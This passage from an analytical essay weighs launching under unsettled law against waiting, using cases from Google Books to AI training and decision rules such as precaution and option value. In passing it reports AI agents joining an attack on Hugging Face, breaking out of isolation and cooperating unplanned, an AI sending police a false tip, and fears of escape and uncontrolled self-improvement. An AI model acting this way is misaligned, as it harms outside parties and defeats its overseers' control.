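Amodei thinks a law should impose a wait of 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic voluntarily chose 14. He could still be sincere, because a long wait would cost Anthropic much less if its rivals had to wait too. The gap also supports the critics' central point, that the public cannot rely on voluntary measures to be as strict as the companies themselves believe they should be. The shorter wait may have cost Anthropic little. *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after the announcement, though a single morning's prices are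 weak evidence of the delay's long-term cost.

Voluntary promises can also become legally binding. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Each company writes its own framework, but the state can fine a company that doesn't follow it.

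## What the cases have in common and where they differ

In six of the eight cases a company launched first, and in the other two scientists or developers held back.

| Case | Kind of unsettledness | Time to a firm answer | Who decided | Who bore the harm meanwhile | Could it be undone? | What the actor paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's cached pages | General rule, unclear application | About 8 years | A US trial court; Belgian courts disagreed | Site owners, slightly | Yes, copies expired within weeks | Legal costs; a settlement in Belgium |
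| Google Books | General rule, unclear application | Over 11 years | A US appeals court | Authors and publishers | Partly, since libraries also hold copies | Legal costs; a settlement with publishers |
| Uber | Fairly clear rule, weak enforcement | 2 years in Pennsylvania; varied elsewhere | Mostly legislatures | Taxi owners, people in traffic | Not the taxi owners' losses | Fines; A$271.8 million in Australia |
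| AI training | General rule, unclear application | None yet for generative AI | Courts, case by case | Authors and publishers | Files yes, a book's influence on a model no | Anthropic $1.5 billion; Ross its business |
| Sora 2 | General rule, weak defence | None; closed after 7 months | OpenAI, under pressure from owners | Character owners, people depicted | Partly, since downloads still circulate | No damages known; lost goodwill |
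| AI agents | Old statute, unclear application | None yet | Courts, so far on side issues | Websites, Hugging Face | A purchase yes, a break-in no | Legal costs; California's suit is pending |
| Gene splicing | No specific rule | About 2 years from the pause | NIH, then Cambridge | Scientists whose work waited | Yes, the work resumed | Delay |
| AI laboratories | No specific rule | None yet | The companies themselves | The companies and their customers | Yes, training resumed | Weeks of training, a late release |

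### Time, harm and payment

The quickest answers came from bodies that write rules. NIH issued its guidelines about two years after the biologists' letter, and Pennsylvania legalised Uber's service two years after it reached Philadelphia. Courts took about eight years to settle the question of cached links and more than eleven to settle book scanning, partly because a court cannot act until somebody sues. The first suit over cached links came six years after Google introduced them. The empty AI rows are weaker evidence that the law is slow, because Sora 2 and Perplexity's Comet appeared only in 2025.

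In every launch, people outside the company were harmed while the legal question was open, whereas the geneticists and the AI laboratories, who waited, mostly bore the burden of their own caution. This is almost true by definition, but it gives a company a reason to be too optimistic about its legal position, because others are harmed first if it is wrong.

What companies paid bears little relation to the harm they did. Uber's Australian settlement averaged less than A$34,000 per claimant, far less than a New York taxi medallion had lost in value, while Anthropic paid about a hundred times the likely price of each pirated book. Much of the gap exists because copyright owners can claim fixed sums without proving a loss and taxi owners cannot. Company size also mattered. Ross copied far less than Anthropic, but the cost of its lawsuit forced it to close.

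Companies could reverse a decision most easily when they kept the product on their own computers, as Google did with its cached links and OpenAI with Sora. But neither company could recall copies that other people already held, such as the libraries' scans or downloaded videos.

### How custom becomes law

Judges and legislators often look at what people already do when deciding what the law should allow. Robots.txt began as an unenforced agreement on a mailing list. A judge later treated an author's decision not to use the related no-archive tag as permission, and companies that sign the EU's code for general-purpose AI now promise to obey robots.txt.

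Voluntary precautions can also become requirements. The scientists' recommendations at Asilomar became conditions of NIH grants and then law in Cambridge, and California's SB 53 similarly gives legal force to AI developers' own safety frameworks.

A custom has less authority over people who had no part in making it. Gibson (2007), in *Risk Aversion and Rights Accretion in Intellectual Property Law*, quotes the legal scholar Richard Epstein's example of factory owners who habitually pollute farms. The habit may settle matters among the factories, but "it surely cannot bind farmers". Robots.txt was easier to defend when it governed search, because most site owners wanted the visitors that search engines sent. The new signal for refusing AI training comes from a draft by an Anthropic engineer, and by default, saying nothing counts as not objecting. An author whose work appears on somebody else's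 website had no say in that default and cannot edit that site's robots.txt file.

### How growth makes a ban costly

Officials find it harder to stop a service after it launches, because they then have to take it away from customers rather than only disappoint one company. Uber planned for this, and the plan worked in Miami-Dade, where the county commission would have had to shut down a service with more than 10,000 drivers.

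Judges feel a weaker version of the same pressure, because a federal court must consider the public interest before granting a permanent injunction. This requirement comes from a test that the Supreme Court set out in a 2006 patent case and that appeals courts later applied to copyright.

But growth does not make an infringement lawful, and when damages are counted per work, it increases what the company owes if it loses. A growing company is therefore safest where politicians decide, and much less safe where a private owner can sue for money, as Napster found.

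### How cautious licences narrow fair use

Buying a licence is often the considerate choice for a single company. But Gibson argues that when many cautious people buy licences they do not need, they gradually reduce what everyone else may copy for free, a process he calls doctrinal feedback.

His example is a documentary filmmaker in Cleveland who records a homeless former factory worker singing two lines of a Bruce Springsteen song while holding a copy of *Newsweek*, with the Rock and Roll Hall of Fame in the background. The filmmaker has a decent fair use argument for all three. But a lawsuit could stop the film, and the penalties could far exceed the price of three licences. Distributors and insurers want assurance that nobody will sue, whatever the merits. One film reportedly cost $218 to make and needed another $230,000 in licence fees before a distributor would take it.

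Gibson traces what happens next with some illustrative numbers:

1. In the first year, nobody sells licences for a certain kind of copying, and a user has an 80% chance of winning on fair use. The user buys a licence anyway, to avoid the 20% risk.
2. Others do the same, and by the third year there is an active market in these licences.
3. In the fourth year a judge would see that people normally pay. The chance of winning has fallen from 80% to about 20%.
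4. Similar uses that once seemed safe now look doubtful, so careful people begin to buy licences for those as well.

This effect requires only a vague rule, heavy penalties and courts that habitually treat existing licences as evidence. It can happen without copyright owners lobbying or judges favouring them. *Risk Taking and Rights Balancing in Intellectual Property Law* (Asay, 2019) describes the same worry among scholars and adds that the effect can hamper innovation.

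A user who notices the problem can do little alone, because the defence is weaker when other users pay. Gibson compares this to the prisoner's dilemma. In *Princeton University Press v. Michigan Document Services* (1996), for example, publishers had persuaded many copy shops to pay fees for the packs of readings they printed for students, and then used that market to win against a shop that had refused. A dissenting judge objected that if the publishers had no right to many of those fees, the court should not use the income from them to justify more fees.

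#### The circularity problem

The argument depends on a circularity in the fourth fair use factor, the effect on the market. An owner always loses the fee that an unlicensed copier did not pay. That loss counts as harm only if the owner had a right to the fee, which is what the court is trying to decide.

Courts that noticed this problem have mostly responded by ignoring purely theoretical income. In 1994 the Second Circuit counted only markets that are "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed", and the Supreme Court used a similar test that year. The test gave Google a good defence of its cached links, since nobody was selling licences for them. It does not stop Gibson's loop, because a market will look traditional once enough cautious users buy licences. It also helps little when a technology is new and nobody can say which markets copyright owners are likely to develop.

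AI training raises that problem now. Judges Alsup and Chhabria refused to count lost training fees, but Judge Bibas counted them against Ross. Skadden's *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (2025) says he did so partly because Ross had not offered enough evidence that no potential market for training data existed. It is close to impossible to prove that nobody would ever develop a market, so whoever has to prove it will usually lose the point. Thomson Reuters had some support for a potential market because, as Montgomery-Reeves noted on appeal, it had trained its own search tools on the headnotes. That shows the headnotes were valuable for training, but not that anybody sold licences for it, and Thomson Reuters says it had refused to sell Ross one.

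The appeals court that ruled against Ross had shown in April 2026 that evidence of harm can decide a fair use case. It found that UpCodes, a website that republished copyrighted technical standards adopted into building codes, had probably made fair use of them. Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* attributes the result to the copyright owner's failure to prove that UpCodes had taken its market.

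#### How well the argument fits AI

Gibson expected people who copy without a licence to be too few, small and quiet to affect custom much. AI developers kept quiet too, but they include some of the richest companies in the world, and they copied without permission on a scale that no cautious filmmaker could offset. His prediction that visible copying would lead to licences much more often than hidden copying has held up better. Developers took most training text without paying, but OpenAI signed a licence with Disney within three months of Sora putting Hollywood characters on users' screens.

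The Meta employee who opposed paying for even one book was in effect worried about doctrinal feedback, although that is an ugly reason for paying nobody. A large developer could also use this effect against its rivals. Gibson (2007), in *Accidental Rights*, considered how an enterprise such as Google Book Search might manipulate it. One obvious way is to buy licences that smaller competitors cannot afford, so that they have to explain to a judge why they did not pay.

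A company can protect itself a little by stating in the licence that it does not accept that it needs one. Such clauses have had some success in patent law, and MedImmune did something similar when it paid royalties under protest. Gibson wants courts to examine licences more sceptically, as they already do in patent cases. That seems right, since a payment made out of fear of a lawsuit is weak evidence of what the law requires.

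### Why history favours the bold

People who advise a company to launch first and fight later usually mention Google or Uber and seldom mention Aereo, which also launched a popular service on a disputed reading of the law and went bankrupt. Ross is better known than most failures only because its lawsuit continued after it shut down. A start-up that runs out of money sooner may leave no ruling to study.

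Products that were never launched are harder still to find. Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, looked for abandoned AI systems in a public database of AI incidents and controversies. They searched 2,109 entries for words such as "suspension" and "withdrawal", read the 143 matches, and excluded those in which the system had come back or had not involved AI, which left 91 cases. In 85% of these, developers had dropped the system only after release. The share is that high because a database built from news reports rarely records projects cancelled before launch.

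To find the others, the researchers surveyed 28 people who work on AI systems. The respondents described 12 abandoned projects, most of which ended before release, and 5 that they thought should have been abandoned. Legal concerns played a part in about two-fifths of the database cases but in only one of the 17 from the survey, where the main reasons were technical difficulties, money and office politics.

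This is slight evidence against the idea that unsettled law leads organisations to quietly drop large numbers of AI products. The survey was small and drew on professional networks, and respondents may not have counted an idea that a lawyer rejected in the first week as a project. The reasons organisations give are also unreliable. When Stanford withdrew Alpaca, a language model that critics had faulted for producing misinformation, its spokesperson mentioned only the cost of keeping it running. OpenAI did not mention copyright when it explained why it was closing Sora, nor did Microsoft when it closed its book search, and outsiders cannot tell how much copyright mattered in either decision.

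Abandonment is also often temporary. Uber suspended its self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona, but continued in Pittsburgh. A product whose withdrawal looks like caution in one year's records may be on sale the next year under another name.

Knowing how a dispute ended also makes the result look more predictable than it was. Gibson cites a leading copyright treatise's observation that in the Supreme Court's three major fair use decisions up to then, every level of review had overturned the one below. Bibas reversed himself over Ross, and an appeals court threw out the injunction against Perplexity five months after a judge granted it. Google's lawyers in 2004 could not have known that they would win, and a company that copies their strategy because they won does not know how likely that strategy was to succeed.

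In hindsight, people judge caution unfairly in the opposite way. A pause that prevents a disaster looks like wasted time because nobody sees the disaster, so people can't tell it from a pause that prevents nothing. The biologists of 1974 could eventually tell, because later experiments showed that the danger was much smaller than they had feared.

### Where the older cases do not carry over to frontier AI

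Much of what frontier developers do still resembles the older cases. When a company copies books or sends a shopping agent to a website, the harm is mostly financial, the injured party usually finds out, and a court can order payment. The comparison does not hold for models that can attack computer systems or help build their own successors.

Proceed-then-litigate depends on the company being able to pay if it loses, as Anthropic could. If an AI system disabled hospitals or a payment network, the losses could exceed everything its developer owned. Beyond that point, the developer would pay no more for a larger disaster, so the threat of damages gives it too little reason to be careful. Damages also could not bring back people who had died.

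Lawsuits are also slow compared with the technology. The median federal civil case that goes to trial takes nearly three years to reach it, while Amodei proposes waiting 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to build the next one. A ruling on one model could arrive after its developer had replaced it several times. The delay mattered less for Google's cached links, which worked much the same way in 2006 as in 1998. It is worse when harm is sudden. For example, about 700 of OpenAI's agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face before the company disclosed it.

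Many of the people at risk would not be parties to any lawsuit. Authors could look up their own books on Google, and the Authors Guild could sue for them. But the Philadelphia police did not learn for two months that an AI model had sent them a false tip. People who bank online had no part in deciding whether AI laboratories should search for flaws in the encryption that protects them, and they would struggle to trace a theft back to that research. A settlement between a developer and a publisher does nothing for the police or for people who bank online.

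The geneticists' pause is a closer match in one respect, because they too feared a harm that could spread by itself. But their bacterium stayed the same, so what scientists learned about K12 at Falmouth remained useful for decades. A reassuring test of one AI model is much weaker evidence about the next, because the developer will have trained the next one to be more capable.

The same episode is a warning to people who expect the worst of AI, because the size of an imagined disaster is no evidence that it will happen. AI developers have more evidence than Berg's committee had, since their agents have already broken into another company's systems. That break-in shows that isolation can fail and that agents can cooperate in ways nobody planned, but it was far smaller than the disasters people fear.

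## Rules for deciding, tested on the cases

A company deciding today cannot know which of the earlier cases its own will resemble. Economists, lawyers and philosophers have proposed rules for choosing under that kind of uncertainty. Most were writing for governments, but a company can apply the same reasoning to its own launch.

### Pricing the legal risk

A company can treat a possible lawsuit as an uncertain cost, multiplying the chance of losing by what it would have to pay and launching if the expected gain is larger. Calfee and Craswell (1985) found in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* that a vague legal standard can make such a company either too careful or not careful enough.

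Their example is a railway whose sparks may set fire to neighbouring fields. The more trains it runs, the more it gains and the more damage it risks. A court will later decide whether it took reasonable care, and the railway can only guess where the court will draw the line. If it loses, it pays for all the damage. The best level of risk for society is the one at which a little more would cost the farmers exactly what it gained the railway. The railway's own gain from going slightly beyond that level is:

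(1 − F) × L′ − F′ × L

L is the expected damage, and F is the chance that the court finds the railway liable. L′ and F′ are the amounts by which a small extra step raises L and F.

The first half of the formula is the extra damage that the railway expects not to pay for, which encourages it to go too far. The second half discourages it, because each step also raises the chance that it will have to pay for all the damage, including damage it would have caused anyway. Suppose the expected damage is 100, the chance of liability is 30%, and a small extra step adds 2 to the damage. If the step raises the chance of liability by one percentage point, the railway gains 1.4 and loses 1, so it goes ahead. If the step raises the chance by two points, the railway gains 1.4 and loses 2, so it stops short of the level that is best for society.

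The effect of vagueness therefore depends heavily on how much the railway must pay for a slight violation. If it had to pay only for the damage beyond what a careful operator would have caused, the second half of the formula would disappear, and vagueness could only encourage risk.

American copyright law imposes steep all-or-nothing liability, since a company that loses on fair use normally owes at least $750 per work. As the model predicts, Gibson's documentary filmmaker buys licences that fair use probably makes unnecessary. Uber did the opposite in Miami-Dade, also as the model predicts, because fines of less than $400 a driver gave it little to lose by going further.

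Anthropic could have made this calculation before it downloaded pirated books. Buying and scanning the 482,460 books in its settlement would have cost about $22 million. The minimum statutory damages for them come to about $362 million, so buying was cheaper if piracy raised the chance of owing that minimum by more than about six percentage points. The case for buying is weaker if we compare the $320 million cost of buying and scanning books for all seven million files with the $1.5 billion that Anthropic eventually paid, which raises the threshold to about 21 points. Neither threshold includes the value of the time that piracy saved.

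The way regulators enforce the law also affects how much legal uncertainty costs firms. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* (2017) describes regulators with limited resources who pursue the most flagrant violations. A firm that complies by a wide margin gains nothing over one that barely complies, but a firm on the wrong side of the line pays more the further over it is, so not knowing where the line lies is costly. *Probabilistic Compliance* argues that reducing this uncertainty tends to bring firms closer to what the law requires and also to benefit them.

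Critics object that this approach treats legal penalties as fees. A fine for blocking a hospital entrance, unlike a parking charge, does not buy permission. The objection is weaker while the law really is unsettled, because the company is not choosing to break a known rule, and copyright law deals with honest mistakes through damages. It is much stronger once a court has ruled, as one had against Uber in Philadelphia, because Hughes's duty to obey then applies.

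Pricing is also flawed even before a ruling, because what companies pay bears little relation to the harm they do. A price the company could not afford is a good reason not to launch, but a low price is weak evidence that the launch is acceptable.

### Allowing by default

Thierer (2016), in *Permissionless Innovation*, argues that governments should normally let people try out new technologies and business models without asking first. Anyone who wants to restrict a product in advance should have to make a compelling case that it will bring serious harm, and society can deal with other problems as they appear. His main reason is that people learn by trial and error, including from failures. He also argues that officials who guard against every worst case prevent the best outcomes too.

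Thierer accepts that precaution may make sense when a harm is highly probable, physical, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic, and that governments are right to restrict uranium and bazookas. Thierer also distinguishes precautions that a government imposes from those that people choose. A precaution that would make a bad law may still be wise for a family or a business.

Uber is one of Thierer's examples of a service that officials tried to stifle. His rule works well for the limits on taxi numbers, since nobody could show that a few thousand more cars for hire would be catastrophic, and riders gained a lot. It is less convincing for fingerprint checks. An assault by a driver is physical and irreversible, but it is rare and not catastrophic, so it does not meet all the conditions on Thierer's list. Yet Austin required the checks and kept most of the benefit of ride-sharing. Thierer does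 want a cost-benefit analysis of each proposed restriction, and a cheap safety check might pass that test.

The feared harm from gene splicing was physical and possibly catastrophic, but in 1974 nobody could say it was probable, so a government following Thierer's rule would probably not have banned the experiments. The biologists' own pause is the kind of private caution he approves of. The Cambridge ordinance, which bound every laboratory in the city, is harder to reconcile with his rule.

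David Collingridge, a scholar of science and technology, identified a problem for anyone who plans to deal with harms as they appear. He thought that society can easily change a new technology but does not yet know what is wrong with it, and that by the time people know, "control has become costly and slow" (Croy, 1996, *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*). In 1908 it would have been easy to redesign the car, but nobody could foresee its effects on the air. By the time everybody could see them, whole economies depended on cars.

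*Social Control of Technological Risks* attributes part of the difficulty of controlling an established technology to the groups that form around it and want it to continue. Uber tried to create such groups on purpose. It planned to become "too big to ban" before officials used the early period in which it was easy to control.

Thierer answers that people usually adapt to new technologies. That is true of most inventions, but adapting can be expensive for some, such as taxi medallion owners.

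Collingridge recommended making decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that people can discover mistakes quickly and cheaply and then quickly stop the harm. Google's cached links did well by this standard, but ride-sharing did badly, since nobody could restore a medallion's value.

Croy objects that ease of correction costs money, and that a developer who cannot foresee the mistakes cannot tell how much to spend on it. Nobody in 1908 could have budgeted for monitoring air pollution. But Croy points out that most technologies lie between complete ignorance and full knowledge. An electric car in 1990 was much easier to assess than a petrol car in 1908. Croy suggests developing several versions of an uncertain technology and making sure that some are easy to correct. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, add that many small units leave society more choices than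 a few very large ones that depend on specialised infrastructure.

Thierer's default is easiest to defend for products that pass Collingridge's test. A chatbot that runs on its developer's own computers passes because the developer can change it overnight. A model that anyone can download fails as soon as it is released, so its developer should have to show more before releasing it.

### Precaution, weak and strong

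Versions of the precautionary principle differ greatly in strength. The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted in 1992, contains a weak one: where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The Wingspread statement, by a group of scientists, lawyers, officials and environmentalists who met in 1998, goes further and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity. The strictest version described in Sunstein's *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) would ban any activity that might cause substantial harm unless its supporters can show that it poses no appreciable risk.

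The geneticists' 1974 letter was a weak form of precaution, since they asked for a limited deferral that imposed little burden. The 1976 guidelines combined several strengths of precaution, banning some experiments and setting containment levels as a margin of safety for the rest.

Sunstein, an American legal scholar, accepts the weak version and thinks any reasonable person would. He still considers it useful, because some people do demand certainty. In one survey, nearly a fifth of Americans wanted no costly steps against global warming until they were sure it was a problem. He objects to the strong version, which he calls paralysing. Regulation, inaction and everything in between carry some risk, so a principle that forbids risky steps forbids all of them. Sunstein thinks people fail to notice this because they feel losses more keenly than missed gains and pay most attention to the dangers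 that come easily to mind.

The flaws that AI models found in internet encryption in 2026 illustrate the objection. Continuing the research and stopping it both carried risks, so a strict precautionary principle would have forbidden both.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* replies that Sunstein attacks a version of the principle that few people hold. Most versions apply only to serious threats, and the dangers of acting and of not acting are seldom equal. People can take precautions against the larger danger, provided that doing so does not raise the overall danger. This works for gene splicing, where a few months' delay was a small harm compared with a possible epidemic. It does not help much with encryption, because outsiders cannot tell which danger is larger.

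A third version applies only to catastrophes. Sunstein himself defended one in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), arguing that people underestimate enormous losses and that nobody can calculate the odds of some disasters. Its usual form is maximin, choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner gives the example of a choice between two gambles with unknown odds. In one you either receive $100 or get shot, and in the other you receive $50 or get a slap on the wrist. Most people would take the second.

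Maximin gives silly answers if people apply it everywhere, so Gardiner limits it to cases that meet four conditions:

- Nobody can reliably estimate the probabilities.
- The people choosing care little about what they could gain beyond the safe option.
- The other options could end in an outcome that nobody could accept.
- That outcome is realistic.

Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, argues that whether to avoid the worst case depends on how much worse it is than the other bad outcomes and how much people lose by avoiding it. Banning a technology that might yield $2 billion a year, or at worst lose $10 million, would be foolish even if nobody knew the odds.

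The 1974 deferral meets Gardiner's conditions well, since it affected a small part of the field for a short time. So does OpenAI's pause of September 2026, which lasted eleven days. An indefinite halt to frontier AI meets the first condition, because nobody has a sound basis for saying whether the chance of a disaster within 50 years is 10% or 60%. But it fails the second, at least for people who expect AI to improve medicine or raise incomes. Sunstein makes the same point about the gains from AI. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days falls between the short pauses and the indefinite halt, since the delay would be a real loss but would not give up the benefits permanently.

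### Keeping options open

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied decisions such as whether to develop a wilderness. Development is permanent, but a wilderness left alone can still be developed later, when people know more about what it is worth. Economists call the advantage of being able to use that later knowledge quasi-option value. According to the OECD, it exists only when there is uncertainty, an irreversible step, and a chance to learn more.

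Suppose a company can launch a product now and earn 10 immediately. The product will then either earn another 40, with a probability of 0.7, or lose 100, with a probability of 0.3. The company could instead give up the 10, wait until it knows which will happen, and launch only if the product will earn the 40.

| Choice | If the product is harmless (0.7) | If it is harmful (0.3) | Expected value |
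|---|---|---|---|
| Launch now, permanent harm | 10 + 40 = 50 | 10 − 100 = −90 | 8 |
| Wait and learn | 40 | 0 | 28 |
| Launch now, harm can be undone for 5 | 10 + 40 = 50 | 10 − 5 = 5 | 36.5 |

Waiting is better than launching now, because it is worth 28 and launching now is worth 8. Waiting is worth 28 only because the company can use what it learns. A company that overlooked this would value waiting at nothing, since a blind launch later would be worth 28 − 30, or −2, and so it would launch now. The quasi-option value here is therefore 28. With these numbers, launching now is the better choice only if the chance of harm is below 10%.

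The last row supports Collingridge. If the company can undo the harm cheaply, launching beats waiting by 8.5, so it should be willing to pay up to that much to make the product correctable. This answers Croy's question about how much ease of correction to buy, but only for a company that has the numbers.

The rule does not forbid permanent steps. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, stress that irreversibility reduces the net benefit of acting, which may still be positive. They also explain that waiting is pointless when only the act itself yields the information, which strengthens the case for doing at least some of it. An oil company learns whether there is oil under the seabed mainly by drilling, whereas biologists can learn whether a forest's plants have medical uses without anyone cutting down the forest.

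Gene splicing was like the forest, because scientists learned most of what they needed to know from the specialists at Falmouth and the test on mice, without anyone running a risky experiment in an ordinary laboratory. The legal question in AI training is more like the oil field, since no court would have ruled if every developer had waited. But a single developer can wait while another goes ahead. Anyone who held off until June 2025 learned from Anthropic's and Meta's cases without paying for them. Ross bore the expense of a case that set a precedent others will use. A company with doubts about both safety and the law usually has more reason to wait on the safety question.

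Sunstein (2008) points out in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that "irreversible" is ambiguous. Time runs one way, so any loss is irreversible in a sense, including the sales a company loses by waiting. The calculation still works, because it counts the lost 10 and uses the cost of undoing the harm instead of labelling the harm irreversible. It works less well when nobody can estimate the probabilities.

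The calculation also leaves out who suffers the loss. If the 100 falls entirely on other people, launching is worth 38 to the company and waiting still 28, so a company that thinks only of its own profit will launch. With these numbers, it will wait only if it expects to bear more than a third of the harm.

### Legitimacy

A company could follow any of these rules in secret and rely entirely on its own judgement. Genus and Stirling argue that people who cite Collingridge tend to neglect accountability, although much of his work was about giving influence over technology to people who are normally excluded. The Wingspread statement requires a process that is open, informed and democratic and includes the people who may be affected. The philosopher Simon Caney argues, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that when rich countries gamble with the climate, they take the benefits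 and poor countries bear most of the risk. These ideas suggest four tests of a launch: whether the company is open about it, whether people have a real way to object, whether the company compensates those it harms, and whether those who bear the risk have a say.

Google's book scanning passes the first test because Google announced the project. It partly passes the second, because only authors who heard of the project could opt out. Google paid authors nothing for search and snippets, which is easier to defend because most of them probably lost little. Authors had no say before scanning began.

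Cambridge did much better in 1976, because a board of residents that could have recommended a ban questioned both sides before Harvard's new laboratory opened.

A say for everyone affected can easily become a veto for established businesses, such as taxi owners or Thomson Reuters, over their own competitors.

Whoever decides should count everyone affected and give none of them a veto. Passengers had a stake in taxi rules too, and a fair process would have had to include their views. Cambridge heard both supporters and opponents of gene splicing but kept them off the board. Owners can also receive compensation without control, as authors did in Anthropic's settlement.

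Genus and Stirling see a different danger, that organisers will consult the public only about how to carry out a plan they have already chosen. OpenAI's talks with studios a week before Sora 2 were similar, because the company had already chosen an opt-out.

### Middle courses

Several arrangements between a full launch and no launch let a company satisfy more than one of these rules at once.

**A declaratory judgment** lets a company get a court's answer without first running up damages. It works best against one known opponent, as it did for MedImmune. Perplexity might have sought one after Amazon demanded in writing that it stop, since the two companies plainly had a dispute. Ross knew whose notes it wanted to copy, but a court might have called the dispute hypothetical until Ross had copied some. A developer that trains on millions of works could at least use a ruling against one large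 publisher as a guide to its position with other rights holders.

**Regulatory sandboxes** let companies test products under a regulator's supervision. The EU's AI Act requires every member state to provide one for AI. A company in a sandbox remains liable for damage it causes to others, but regulators will not fine it under the Act if it follows the agreed plan in good faith. Virginia's temporary permits for Uber and Lyft were a rough equivalent.

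*Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026) argues that lawmakers cannot remove all legal uncertainty in advance and should not try. The Act uses broad terms that somebody has to turn into tests a particular system can pass or fail. Sandboxes let developers and regulators work out those tests together and report what they learn to the people who write the rules. If officials fixed every detail now, the rules could not benefit from that experience. The argument is reasonable for requirements such as risk management, where companies and regulators both lack experience. But a sandbox cannot settle whether training on a novel infringes copyright, because a regulator cannot waive the novelist's right to sue.

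**Staged release** is useful when a company can get the information it needs only by launching. In the invented example, suppose the company would learn nothing by waiting, but a trial at a tenth of the scale would show whether the product is harmful. The trial earns 1 at once. If the product proves harmless, the company expands and earns the later 40, and if not, it loses 10. The expected value is 1 + 28 − 3, or 26, compared with 8 for a full launch. OpenAI's restrictions on Astra follow this logic. Staged release fails if the harm appears only at a large scale, or if the first users can pass the product on to everyone else, as they could with GPT-2.

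**Insurance** makes an outsider put a price on the risk. An insurer that expects to pay for a disaster has a reason to inspect the company's safeguards, which the people at risk usually cannot do. But insurers can be too cautious, and those in Gibson's account wanted licences for uses that were probably fair. They also struggle with rare, enormous disasters. American law addresses this problem in nuclear power by requiring reactor operators to carry private insurance and share the cost of a serious accident at any reactor, up to a cap. AI developers could join a similar pool, which would give each a financial interest in the others' safety.

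**Money set aside for claims** suits cases with many known victims and a small loss for each. A developer could pay a fixed sum per book into a fund that an outsider controls, and the fund would pay authors if the courts ruled against training. Authors would know the money was there, and the developer could show it had not simply risked their income. A payment that depends on a ruling should also be weaker evidence of an ordinary licensing market than a licence fee, so it would reduce the effect Gibson worries about. The drawback is that the money is tied up for years. Anthropic could have afforded that, but Ross could not have set aside much.

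### What competition between laboratories does to each rule

Competition strengthens the temptation to take risks, but it does not damage all the rules equally.

Pricing still works if every laboratory faces the same damages, because a rival that cuts corners would owe as much. But the larger the reward for being first, the less a given sum deters. Pricing also fails if a rival can train in a country where the claim does not apply, as Getty found in its London lawsuit.

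Thierer's default depends on competition, so a race does not defeat it, but a race does undermine his hope that people will take sensible precautions voluntarily. The more freedom a government allows, the more it relies on companies to restrain themselves, and a laboratory that does so may lose customers to one that does not.

How much a laboratory achieves by taking precautions alone depends on the danger. When OpenAI stopped training in September 2026, it removed the risk that its own agents would escape again, whatever its rivals did. A laboratory that fears a model able to improve itself without human control achieves much less by stopping alone, because somebody else may build it. The worst case stays the same, and the laboratory has given up the benefits of continuing for little. The 1974 deferral worked partly because nearly every laboratory in the field observed it. Precaution against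 a shared catastrophe therefore needs a rule that binds all the leading developers, and competition law makes it risky for them to agree on one privately.

A rival that launches first can reduce the value of keeping options open. With the invented figures, waiting is worth 28 because the company can still earn the later 40, while launching at once is worth 8. The rival would have to take more than about 71% of the later earnings before launching at once became the better choice, so a modest loss of market is not a good reason to take a permanent risk. But this assumes that the company bears all the harm. If it bears only half, launching at once is worth 23 to it, and becomes the better choice if a rival would take more than about 18% of the later earnings. Making developers pay for more of the harm they cause therefore weakens the pressure to race, even if the number of competitors stays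 the same.

Some steps toward legitimacy are easy. A laboratory loses little by labelling its agents honestly and would give away few secrets by reporting an accident promptly. Giving a say to the people at risk takes longer. Cambridge needed about seven months, and a laboratory that waited that long while its rivals did not could fall a generation behind. Yet settling the argument early may save some time later, as it did for Biogen, which chose Cambridge partly because the argument there was over.
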